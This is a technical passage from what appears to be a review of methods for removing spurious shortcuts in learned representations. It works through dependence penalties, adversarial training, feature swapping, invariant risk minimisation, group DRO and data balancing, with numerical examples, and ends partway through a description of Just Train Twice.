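*Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), which applies MINE to robot control, makes random pairs by shuffling one of the two variables across the batch. Training then alternates between updating $T$ and updating the encoder. The update to $T$ raises the right-hand side by giving high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. The encoder update lowers the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the estimate. Müller and Berens update $T$ on several extra batches after each encoder update, which makes MINE much slower to train than distance correlation.

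The estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, and minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that the mutual information decreases, as Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*. The encoder can also reduce the estimate by changing the codes in a way that $T$ has not yet learned to detect. A low value is therefore good evidence of independence only if $T$ is flexible and well trained.

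### An MMD penalty that does not measure dependence

Müller and Berens also test a penalty based on MMD. Their formula compares the distribution of $z_1$ over the batch with the distribution of $z_2$:

$$D_{\text{MMD}} = \text{MMD}^2\big(P(z_1),\, P(z_2)\big)$$

This differs from the penalties of Veitch and Makar, which compare the distribution of one representation between two values of the attribute. If the encoder writes the same numbers into both codes, the codes are fully dependent, but their distributions are equal and the MMD is zero. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent but vary around 0 and 5 respectively, the MMD is large.

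In a finite batch, the estimator even slightly favours copies. The estimate averages zero for independent codes with equal distributions, but it is slightly below zero for exact copies because the sum that compares $z_1$ with $z_2$ includes each image's match with itself.

Müller and Berens combined this penalty with rebalancing, which oversamples rare combinations of label and attribute, on images of thin and thick handwritten digits. A nearest-neighbour classifier could then read the stroke thickness from $z_1$ for 98% of test images, compared with 84% after rebalancing alone. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. Copying, which the formula allows, would be a simpler explanation, though they did not test it. An MMD between real and shuffled pairs of codes would measure dependence, and Funke and colleagues mention it as an option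 for their own method.

### The adversarial variant

Adversarial training removes the attribute without giving it a code of its own. The encoder outputs a single code $z$, from which one classifier predicts the label and another, the adversary, predicts the attribute. The encoder and the task classifier minimise

$$\ell\big(C_1(z), Y\big) - \lambda\, \ell\big(C_2(z), V\big)$$

while the adversary $C_2$ minimises its own loss $\ell(C_2(z), V)$. The encoder therefore gains when the adversary fails.

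*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, which lets all three networks be trained in one ordinary step. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights to learn. It leaves the code $z$ unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. The adversary sits above the layer, so it gets the normal gradient and learns to predict the attribute. The encoder gets the reversed gradient and changes $z$ so that the attribute becomes harder to predict. Without the reversal, training would make the attribute easier to predict from $z$. DANN (*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, 2015) uses the same layer with the environment in place of the attribute.

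If the best possible adversary can do no better than guess from the attribute's overall frequency, $z$ contains no information about the attribute. But training uses one particular network as the adversary, and a different classifier may still be able to predict the attribute from $z$ when that network fails.

The adversarial loss also pushes $z$ towards marginal independence from $V$. On correlated data, a strong adversary therefore suppresses the core feature, as an unweighted marginal penalty does. If label and attribute are both balanced and agree in 95% of examples, full independence limits training accuracy to 55%.

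### Feature swapping

In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) use separate codes to make new training examples, because reweighting gives a few minority examples more influence but does not add variety. They tested the effect of variety on a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits, each of which usually appears in its own colour. When minority examples made up 1% of the dataset and half of every batch, accuracy on test images without the colour link was 67.2%. When the dataset had five times as many minority examples but they filled only 1% of each batch, accuracy was 78.0%, with a standard deviation of six points over three runs. A wider variety of minority images seems to have helped more than showing the same ones more often.

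The method has two encoders, one for core features and one for the shortcut, and joins their codes into $z = [z_{\text{core}}; z_{\text{short}}]$. Two classifiers both receive the joined code, but each one's loss updates only its own encoder. Nobody labels the colours. Instead, Lee and colleagues train the shortcut classifier with a loss called generalised cross-entropy, which favours examples that are easy to classify and so steers the classifier towards the shortcut. Each example then gets a weight in the core classifier's loss:

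$$W = \frac{\ell_{\text{short}}}{\ell_{\text{core}} + \ell_{\text{short}}}$$

where the two terms are the cross-entropy losses of the two classifiers on that example. If the shortcut classifier has a loss of 2.0 on a digit in an unusual colour and the core classifier has 0.5, the weight is 0.8. On a digit in its usual colour, with losses of 0.05 and 0.5, the weight is 0.09.

After 10,000 training steps, the method starts shuffling the shortcut codes within each batch, so the shape code of a seven may be paired with the colour code of a three. The core classifier is still trained to predict "seven", while the shortcut classifier is trained to predict "three". If all ten digits are equally common, the new colour code comes from a different digit about nine times in ten, so most of the new pairs act as minority examples. Their shapes come mainly from the dataset's majority examples, which are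 far more varied than its minority examples.

With 1% minority examples, ordinary training reached 52.1% on Colored MNIST. The two encoders with weighted losses reached 74.0%, and delayed swapping raised this to 81.7%. Swapping from the first step gave 72.3%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to poorly separated codes acting as noise. Another reason to delay swapping is that it replaces only $z_{\text{short}}$, so any colour information left in $z_{\text{core}}$ is as strongly correlated with the label as before. Only the weights $W$ counteract that part of the shortcut, and they rely on the shortcut being easier to learn than the core feature. If the core feature were easier, the "shortcut" classifier would learn it and the weights would favour the wrong examples.

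### Why separation without labels needs assumptions

Any method that separates factors without labels for them needs some assumption of this kind. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove this for learning from images alone in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose that two or more independent factors, such as the shape of a bird and the colour of its background, generate the images. Then infinitely many transformations turn these factors into new variables with exactly the same joint distribution, even though changing any one original factor changes all the new variables.

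Rotation gives a simple example. Let $b$ (the bird) and $g$ (the background) be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, and define

$$u = \frac{b+g}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{b-g}{\sqrt 2}$$

Then $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard normal variables. A model that generates images from $u$ and $v$ can produce the same distribution of images as one that uses $b$ and $g$, so no amount of data can show which pair is right. A penalty on dependence does not help, because it is zero for both pairs.

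Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They found that the random seed and the penalty strength affected the separation more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify well-separated models without labels. They stress that suitable assumptions about models and data may still make unsupervised separation possible in practice. Their theorem does not apply directly to the split representation, because attribute labels determine what each of its codes has to predict.

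### What correlated factors do to the penalty

Locatello and colleagues assume that the factors are independent, but shortcuts exist only because factors are dependent. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) study how unsupervised methods behave when two factors are correlated. They give height and foot length as an everyday example.

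Träuble and colleagues test variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code and reconstruct the image from it, under the assumption that the parts of the code are independent. If one part stood for height and another for foot length, this independence would make the model generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they appear in the training data, so it would fit the data badly. They prove that, under their assumptions, a model whose code has independent parts can match the data perfectly only if the code mixes the correlated factors.

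Their experiments on 4,260 models are consistent with this. In images of simple 3D scenes, they correlated the size of an object with the viewing angle. The trained models often had one code that followed the two factors along their correlation and another that captured deviations from it. An entanglement score for these two factors rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 at the strongest setting, while the score for a typical uncorrelated pair stayed near 0.09. A correction fitted to 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor also separated the two factors, often perfectly.

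Labels for every factor do not solve the problem if the loss still demands independence. Take balanced labels and attributes that agree 95% of the time, and suppose that the encoder has found the ideal codes, $z_1 = Y$ and $z_2 = V$. Each of the two agreeing combinations then has a share of 0.475 and each of the others 0.025, whereas all four would have 0.25 under independence. The mutual information is

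$$I(z_1; z_2) = 0.95\,\log_2\frac{0.475}{0.25} + 0.05\,\log_2\frac{0.025}{0.25} \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

out of a possible 1 bit. The distance correlation of these codes is 0.9. A penalty that drives either measure to zero therefore moves the encoder away from the right answer.

Funke and colleagues prove in general that if two attributes share information and training forces their codes to share none, at least one code must lose information about its own attribute. In the example, if $z_2$ holds the attribute exactly, a classifier that uses $z_1$ can predict the label with at most 55% accuracy. If $z_1$ holds the label exactly, the same limit applies to predicting the attribute from $z_2$. The second outcome would be harmless for the task, but the objective weights both classifiers equally, so it does not favour that outcome.

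A third outcome is that both codes become mixtures. Funke and colleagues show this with two correlated quantities (correlation 0.8) that a linear model has to recover from noisy measurements:

| Training objective | Weight on own measurement | Weight on the other | Variance explained, correlated data | Variance explained, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
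| With independent codes | 1.07 | −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| With conditionally independent codes | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Ordinary regression uses each measurement to correct noise in the other. This correction fails when the correlation disappears. The independence constraint makes the model subtract part of the other measurement, so the model depends on the wrong quantity more strongly than ordinary regression does.

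A moderate penalty may still help on correlated data. If both codes are copies of the attribute, they share 1 bit, compared with 0.71 bits for the ideal codes. Reducing the dependence from 1 bit to 0.71 can remove the leak without damaging either code, but any further reduction must damage at least one of them. The penalty keeps pushing the dependence towards zero, so a developer who doesn't know where to stop has to tune $\lambda$.

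### Conditioning on the label or attribute

Funke and colleagues respond by penalising only the dependence that remains once the label or the attribute is known:

$$I(z_1; z_2 \mid Y) + I(z_1; z_2 \mid V)$$

The ideal codes make both terms zero. Among images with the same label, $z_1 = Y$ is constant and so carries no information about $z_2$. The same holds for $z_2 = V$ among images with the same attribute. If $z_1$ also contains the attribute, it varies with $z_2$ among images with the same label, and the first term rises to 0.29 bits. The penalty therefore rises only when information leaks between the codes, and the correlation in the data does not raise it by itself.

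During training, the method selects the images in a batch that share a label and shuffles $z_2$ among them. A discriminator network learns to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The method repeats this for every value of the label and of the attribute. On celebrity faces where most men smiled and most women did not, this cut the error rate on men who were not smiling from 49% to 25%. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same kind of conditional penalty for agents that learn from images.

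Like other conditional penalties, this one has few minority examples in each batch. The shuffling also requires discrete attributes, and the computation grows with their number. Funke and colleagues assume that the attributes generate the image, which makes the task anti-causal. If the image instead causes the label and a confounder links label and attribute, conditioning on the label is as wrong for this penalty as for a causal-constraint penalty.

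Reweighting also avoids this problem. The label and attribute are independent in the weighted data, so the ideal codes have no dependence to penalise.

### Requiring only that all combinations occur

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the requirement further, requiring only that the codes have factorised support. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur, and the support of two codes is factorised if every value of one can occur with every value of the other, however rarely. For example, cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, but either animal can appear on either background. This condition resembles the overlap assumption of Makar and colleagues, but here it is a goal for the codes.

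Their penalty takes every combination of a $z_1$ value and a $z_2$ value from the batch and finds the nearest pair that an actual image produced. It then reports the largest of these distances:

$$D_{\text{support}} = \max_{i,j}\; \min_{k}\; \big\lVert (z_1^{(i)}, z_2^{(j)}) - (z_1^{(k)}, z_2^{(k)}) \big\rVert$$

If both codes are copies of the attribute, the only pairs are (0,0) and (1,1). The combination (0,1) is then a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour, so the penalty is 1. With the ideal codes, minority examples supply the missing pairs and the penalty is zero.

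The encoder could also bring this distance to zero by shrinking all codes to a single point. Roth and colleagues prevent this by requiring the codes to retain enough information to reconstruct the image. On simple 3D scenes where one factor was correlated with all the others, adding the penalty to a standard autoencoder raised a separation score from 38.0 to 63.5 out of 100. The training used no factor labels. The score measures how cleanly each part of the code matches one factor, so it is weak evidence about worst-group accuracy.

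The criterion has two drawbacks for a binary shortcut. First, a batch of 64 images with 95% agreement lacks at least one of the two minority combinations 36% of the time, and the penalty is then above zero even for the ideal codes. Second, $z_1$ can easily satisfy the criterion while remaining almost a pure shortcut. If it copies the attribute on all but a few images, those few can supply the missing pairs and bring the penalty to zero.

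The penalties take these values in the example with 95% agreement, with codes of 0 and 1 and every combination present in the batch:

| Penalty | Ideal codes ($z_1 = Y$, $z_2 = V$) | Copies ($z_1 = z_2 = V$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |
| Distance correlation | 0.9 | 1 |
| MMD between $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information given the label | 0 | 0.29 bits |
| Distance to factorised support | 0 | 1 |

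### Removing the shortcut and ignoring it

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a shortcut as what appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. By that definition, information about the background in a representation is harmless as long as the final classifier gives it no weight.

Dependence penalties and adversaries try to remove shortcut information from the code that the classifier receives. Feature swapping leaves it there, since the core classifier still receives the shortcut code but learns not to rely on it. When Lee and colleagues gave this classifier the colour code of a different image at test time, its accuracy on Colored MNIST fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Rebalancing can also reduce reliance on the shortcut without removing the information. In the experiment with thin and thick digits, stroke thickness was still easy to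 predict from $z_1$ after rebalancing, yet the classifier worked almost as well when the link between digit and thickness was reversed.

A classifier that ignores the shortcut is enough for good worst-group accuracy, and this approach avoids the risk of deleting core features along with the attribute. Removing the attribute from the representation gives more protection if someone later fits a new classifier to that representation using correlated data, because the new classifier could otherwise pick up the shortcut again. Removal is also the goal when the representation must not reveal the attribute, for example a person's sex.

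Each property needs its own test. Testers can check whether a classifier uses the attribute by comparing its accuracy across groups or by swapping the shortcut code, as Lee and colleagues did. They can check whether the attribute is still present by training a new classifier to predict it from $z_1$, but the test images must be balanced. If the label and attribute agree in 95% of the images, a classifier given an ideal $z_1$ that contains only the label would still predict the attribute correctly 95% of the time, compared with half of the time on balanced data.

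## Theory of the alternatives: invariant risk minimisation and group-robust training

Unlike most of the penalties discussed so far, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only environment labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those photographed in another. Pasture is a good clue in both countries, but its reliability changes, while a cow's shape is equally reliable everywhere. Researchers usually pool and shuffle such data before training, which discards the difference between the countries.

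### The two-level objective

IRM searches for a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that solve

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every environment } e$$

where $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$. The outer level minimises the total risk. The inner level restricts the search to representations for which a single classifier is the best possible choice in every environment. With squared loss or cross-entropy, a representation qualifies if examples with the same representation value have the same average label in every environment. Pasture does not qualify, because it indicates a cow more reliably in one country than in the other.

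An exact solution would require the best classifier for each environment every time $\Phi$ changed, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. They first considered the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, but this distance behaves badly near the right answer. If $\Phi$ shrinks the shortcut almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with a very large coefficient, so the distance stays large until the shortcut disappears entirely. The slope of the risk with respect to $w$ has no such jump. They also fixed $w$ at 1 and let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making $\Phi$ smaller and $w$ larger without changing any prediction. The result is IRMv1:

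$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying every output by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in environment $e$. If neither change would, the penalty for that environment is zero.

### A worked example

Let the label, the core feature and the colour each be +1 or −1. The core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in environment A and 80% in environment B, so it predicts the label better than the core feature in both. The two features' errors are independent, and the risk is the average squared difference between prediction and label.

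Consider predictors that multiply a single feature by a number $c$. Let $\rho$ be the average product of feature and label, which is 0.5 for the core feature and 0.8 or 0.6 for colour. Then

$$R^e = c^2 - 2c\rho + 1, \qquad \text{gradient} = 2c\,(c - \rho)$$

For the core feature, $c = 0.5$ makes the gradient zero in both environments. Colour would need 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, so any single value is a compromise:

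| Predictor | Risk in A | Risk in B | Penalty per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × core feature | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.7 × colour | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.0196 |

Summed over both environments, the objective is 1.50 for the core feature and $1.02 + 0.0392\lambda$ for colour. The core feature therefore has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 12 (12.5 with a slightly better scale for colour). This threshold depends heavily on how much the environments differ. If colour agreed 86% of the time in A and 84% in B, its total risk would be the same but its penalty would be 25 times smaller, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 300.

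A network can also combine the features. Minimising the same objective over all weighted sums of core feature and colour gives these coefficients:

| $\lambda$ | Core feature | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0 |

When the weight $\lambda$ is above about 20, the core feature alone determines the sign of the output, so accuracy is 75% however the colours change. The size of the output, and so the model's confidence, still depends noticeably on colour until $\lambda$ is in the thousands. Researchers often start with a small weight and raise it partway through training.

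### The original Colored MNIST result

The example has the same agreement rates as the Colored MNIST task with which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM. In the test environment they reversed the colours, so that colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Over ten runs, they got these accuracies:

| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
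| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No predictor that ignores colour can exceed 75% accuracy here, because a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. IRMv1 came within about six points of the network trained without colour.

However, the comparison favours IRMv1. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues picked the IRMv1 settings with the best results on data that included the test environment, but chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues drew random settings for both methods, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the network they selected for having the best training objective did notably worse on the test data than a predictor that always outputs zero. The result shows that the IRMv1 penalty can remove a shortcut, but not that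 a developer without test data could find the right settings.

Colored MNIST also cannot show whether IRM is better than a conditional penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching the representation's distribution within each class could in principle work equally well, because the digit shapes and label proportions are the same in every environment. IRM should have an advantage when the core features vary between environments, for example if one contained more sevens than another.

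### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for data in which the observed input is a linear mixture of core and spurious variables, and the label is a linear function of the core variables plus noise. The guarantee depends on the input's dimension $d$ and the representation's rank $r$, which is the number of independent directions it keeps. If a predictor is invariant across more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments, it is invariant across all environments. Two random halves of a dataset do not count as different environments, because the shortcut is equally strong in both.

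*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization (2021)* notes that the theorem requires a linear representation and a linear classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend it to non-linear representations but could not. They found, however, that fewer environments often suffice in practice. In simulations with ten core and ten spurious variables, the formula requires about a dozen environments. With only three environments, IRMv1's coefficients were still more accurate than ERM's, in most cases by orders of magnitude.

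Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a sharper condition for classification. In their model, the core features have the same distribution within each class everywhere, while the average values of the spurious features change with the environment. Let $E$ be the number of environments and $d_e$ the number of spurious dimensions. In the linear case with unlimited data:

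- If $E > d_e$, the solution of the IRM objective uses only the core features (apart from degenerate cases).
- If $E \le d_e$, a predictor that uses spurious features can satisfy the IRM condition exactly and have lower risk than the best core predictor.

For example, suppose two spurious features have equal noise, and their averages for the positive class are 2 and 1 in one hospital and 1 and 2 in another, with the signs reversed for the negative class. Each feature alone varies between hospitals, but their sum averages 3 in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. IRM therefore allows the sum, and using it lowers the risk. A third hospital with averages of 3 and 1 would rule it out, because the sum would average 4 there, and no other combination of the two features has the same average in all three hospitals.

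In general, with $E$ environments and $d_e$ spurious dimensions, up to $d_e + 1 - E$ spurious directions can survive, so ten hospitals and 100 spurious dimensions may leave 91. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the condition and have a lower error rate than the core predictor wherever the surviving shortcut is strong enough. With a single shortcut, two environments can be enough. This fits the 2026 text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, who planted one shortcut at two strengths and trained only a linear layer. They got better accuracy than ERM in all nine settings after reversing the shortcut.

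### The non-linear case

More environments may not help a non-linear representation. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around each environment's typical spurious features, wide enough to contain nearly all of its training examples. They then construct a predictor that uses only the core features inside the balls, but outside them uses all features exactly as an ERM predictor would.

On the training data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the best core predictor. The share of examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions, and with 1,000 dimensions it can be below one in a trillion. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of that share. But if a new hospital's spurious features are far enough from those in training, nearly all of its examples fall outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations also reverse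 strongly enough, the predictor's error rate there exceeds 97%.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and achieves a near-optimal value of the penalised objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network would need an abrupt boundary around the training data, which ordinary training may rarely produce. The construction still rules out a general guarantee for IRMv1 with non-linear representations, unless the training environments cover the range of spurious features that occur later. If they do cover it, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM or distributionally robust training to do just as well.

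### When the gradient penalty misses the invariant predictor

The IRMv1 penalty can also fail on data as simple as the worked example. Kamath and colleagues let the core feature agree with the label 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%. The core feature is now the better predictor in both environments, so the problem looks easier. Yet as $\lambda$ grows without limit, IRMv1 converges on a predictor that uses colour more than ERM does:

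| Predictor | Core coefficient | Colour coefficient | Training risks | Risk with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Core feature only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1, unlimited $\lambda$ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.30 and 0.33 | 0.76 |

(These risks follow from the coefficients. Kamath and colleagues halve the squared loss, and on that scale they list 0.28 for ERM with colour reversed, where their coefficients give 0.30.)

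A short calculation explains the failure. Let the predictor be $a \times$ core $+\; b \times$ colour, and let $r$ and $\rho$ be the average products of core feature and colour with the label. The gradient is zero if

$$a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\,r\rho = ar + b\rho$$

For this to hold at two different values of $\rho$, the terms that contain $\rho$ must cancel, which requires $b = 0$ or $a = 1/(2r)$. Setting $b = 0$ gives the core predictor (or a constant zero). If $a = 1/(2r)$, then $b^2 = \tfrac12 - 1/(4r^2)$, which has a solution only if the core feature agrees with the label at least 85% of the time. At 90%, $r = 0.8$ and the solution is $a = 0.625$, $b = 0.33$, the predictor in the last row. Its gradient is zero at every value of $\rho$, so more environments of the same kind cannot rule it out. It also has a lower training risk than the core predictor when colour agrees with the label more than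 about 71% of the time on average.

This failure does not occur on the original Colored MNIST because its labels are noisy enough that the core feature agrees with them only 75% of the time. The full IRM condition also rules out the unwanted predictor. That predictor has four outputs, one for each combination of core feature and colour, and the average label for some of them differs between environments. An unrestricted classifier $w$ could exploit that difference, so no single $w$ would be optimal in every environment. IRMv1 does not detect the difference because its $w$ can only multiply all the outputs by the same number.

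The damage was milder in neural networks. With a fully connected network on coloured digits, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss in the failing case. IRMv1 did worse relative to ERM when Kamath and colleagues used a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the theory.

### Sampling noise and later variants

A very large $\lambda$ is risky with finite data, although the worked example suggests a large one. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the core feature agreed with the label 75% of the time and changed the rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. The only predictor that then satisfied the zero-gradient condition exactly was a constant zero, which is useless. A developer therefore needs a $\lambda$ large enough to suppress the shortcut but small enough that noise in the core feature doesn't rule out useful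 predictors. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

VREx, which penalises differences in risk between environments, works in the 90% example. The unwanted predictor has risks of 0.30 and 0.33, so VREx penalises it, and the core predictor has the lowest risk of the predictors whose risk is equal across environments. But equal risks are the wrong goal if one hospital makes more diagnostic errors than another, because the core predictor's risk then differs between hospitals too. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that VREx and several other alternatives can fail, as IRM can, when there are too few environments or the representation is non-linear.

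*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) tests a counterpart to IRM called MRI on two versions of Colored MNIST. On one version, test risk was 0.73 for ERM, 0.47 for the better of two ways of training IRMv1, and 0.29 for the better MRI variant, against 0.24 for an oracle. IRMv1 trained the other way had a risk of 0.69 on both training and test data. Always predicting 50% gives the same risk for a balanced binary label under cross-entropy loss, so the penalty had probably removed the core feature along with the shortcut. The comparison shows that a better constraint and a better optimiser can help on planted shortcuts, but it does not address the shortage of environments.

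More than one predictor can satisfy even the exact IRM condition. Kamath and colleagues construct data with two features, either of which gives an invariant predictor on its own. One predictor's accuracy varies between environments because its feature's informative values are rarer in some of them. IRM selects the predictor with the lower training risk, which may have the higher worst-case risk in new environments.

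### Group DRO

The objective of group DRO is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. The maximum over groups equals the maximum over all mixtures of those groups, so a low value guarantees a low loss however the proportions of the groups change.

In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, every group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights sum to 1. Each step raises the weights of groups with high losses $\ell_g$ and then updates the network on the weighted loss. With step size $\eta$, the update is

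$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta = 1$, the numerators are $0.5 \times 1.22$ and $0.5 \times 3.32$, so the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses did not change, a second step would give 0.12 and 0.88. Normally the extra weight brings the second group's loss down, and the weights stop changing once the highest losses are equal. An earlier algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the error of their version after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

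Whether group DRO removes a shortcut depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups in the worked example are the two environments, the worst one is B, where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time. The best predictor for B gives the core feature a coefficient of 0.35 and colour 0.49. Colour is still useful in B, so minimising the worst-group loss keeps it. If the groups are instead combinations of label and colour, any positive coefficient on colour raises the loss in the groups where colour misleads, and the best predictor uses only the core feature, with a coefficient of 0.5. Arjovsky and colleagues make a related argument for IRM, that robust training over environments prepares a model for mixtures of those environments, whereas an invariant model can work whatever the strength of the shortcut.

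A group with many wrong labels can also dominate the maximum, because its loss stays high however long the network trains. Arjovsky and colleagues mention a standard remedy of subtracting a separate baseline from each environment's loss, but someone has to choose the baselines.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

A large network can fit every training example. All group losses are then close to zero, the maximum is no higher than the average, and group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 that group DRO works much better when something prevents a perfect fit. They used early stopping or a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights, raising its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Their worst-group test accuracies were:

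| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

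Regularisation makes ERM worse on both image datasets because a network that can't fit every example gets some wrong, and with ERM those are the rare ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on the training data was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation also makes training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy, so group DRO's gain on the training data carries over to the test data. On MultiNLI, a stronger weight penalty did not help and only early stopping did.

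Small groups still overfit more than large ones. In the regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land backgrounds. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

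### Balancing the groups

Sampling every group equally often fixes the group weights, which is simpler than changing them during training as group DRO does. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods. After tuning both, they found worst-group accuracy of 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO on Waterbirds, and 83.3% and 88.9% respectively on CelebA. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, slightly below ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling seems to have given the rare group too much weight there, which reduced performance on the others.

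For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives a worst loss of 1.0.

Balancing has two main forms:

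- Reweighting keeps all the data and gives rare groups more influence.
- Subsampling discards random examples until every group is as small as the smallest.

Subsampling Waterbirds leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Although this discards most of the data, it has an advantage in large networks. With reweighting, a large network can still use the background to classify the majority and memorise the rest. In the subsampled data, the groups are equal in size, so the background no longer predicts the label. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that making networks larger increased worst-group error with reweighting but reduced it with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network trained on subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a smaller, reweighted one.

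Both forms need group labels on the training set. Balancing only the classes doesn't need them, but it leaves most of the shortcut in place. If we remove landbirds from Waterbirds until they match the waterbirds in number, about 95% of each kind will still have its usual background. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared class and group balancing with more elaborate methods. Balancing matched the best reported accuracy, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them.

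### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) replaces group labels on the training set with the mistakes of a first network:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on data that repeat those examples $k$ times and include all others once.

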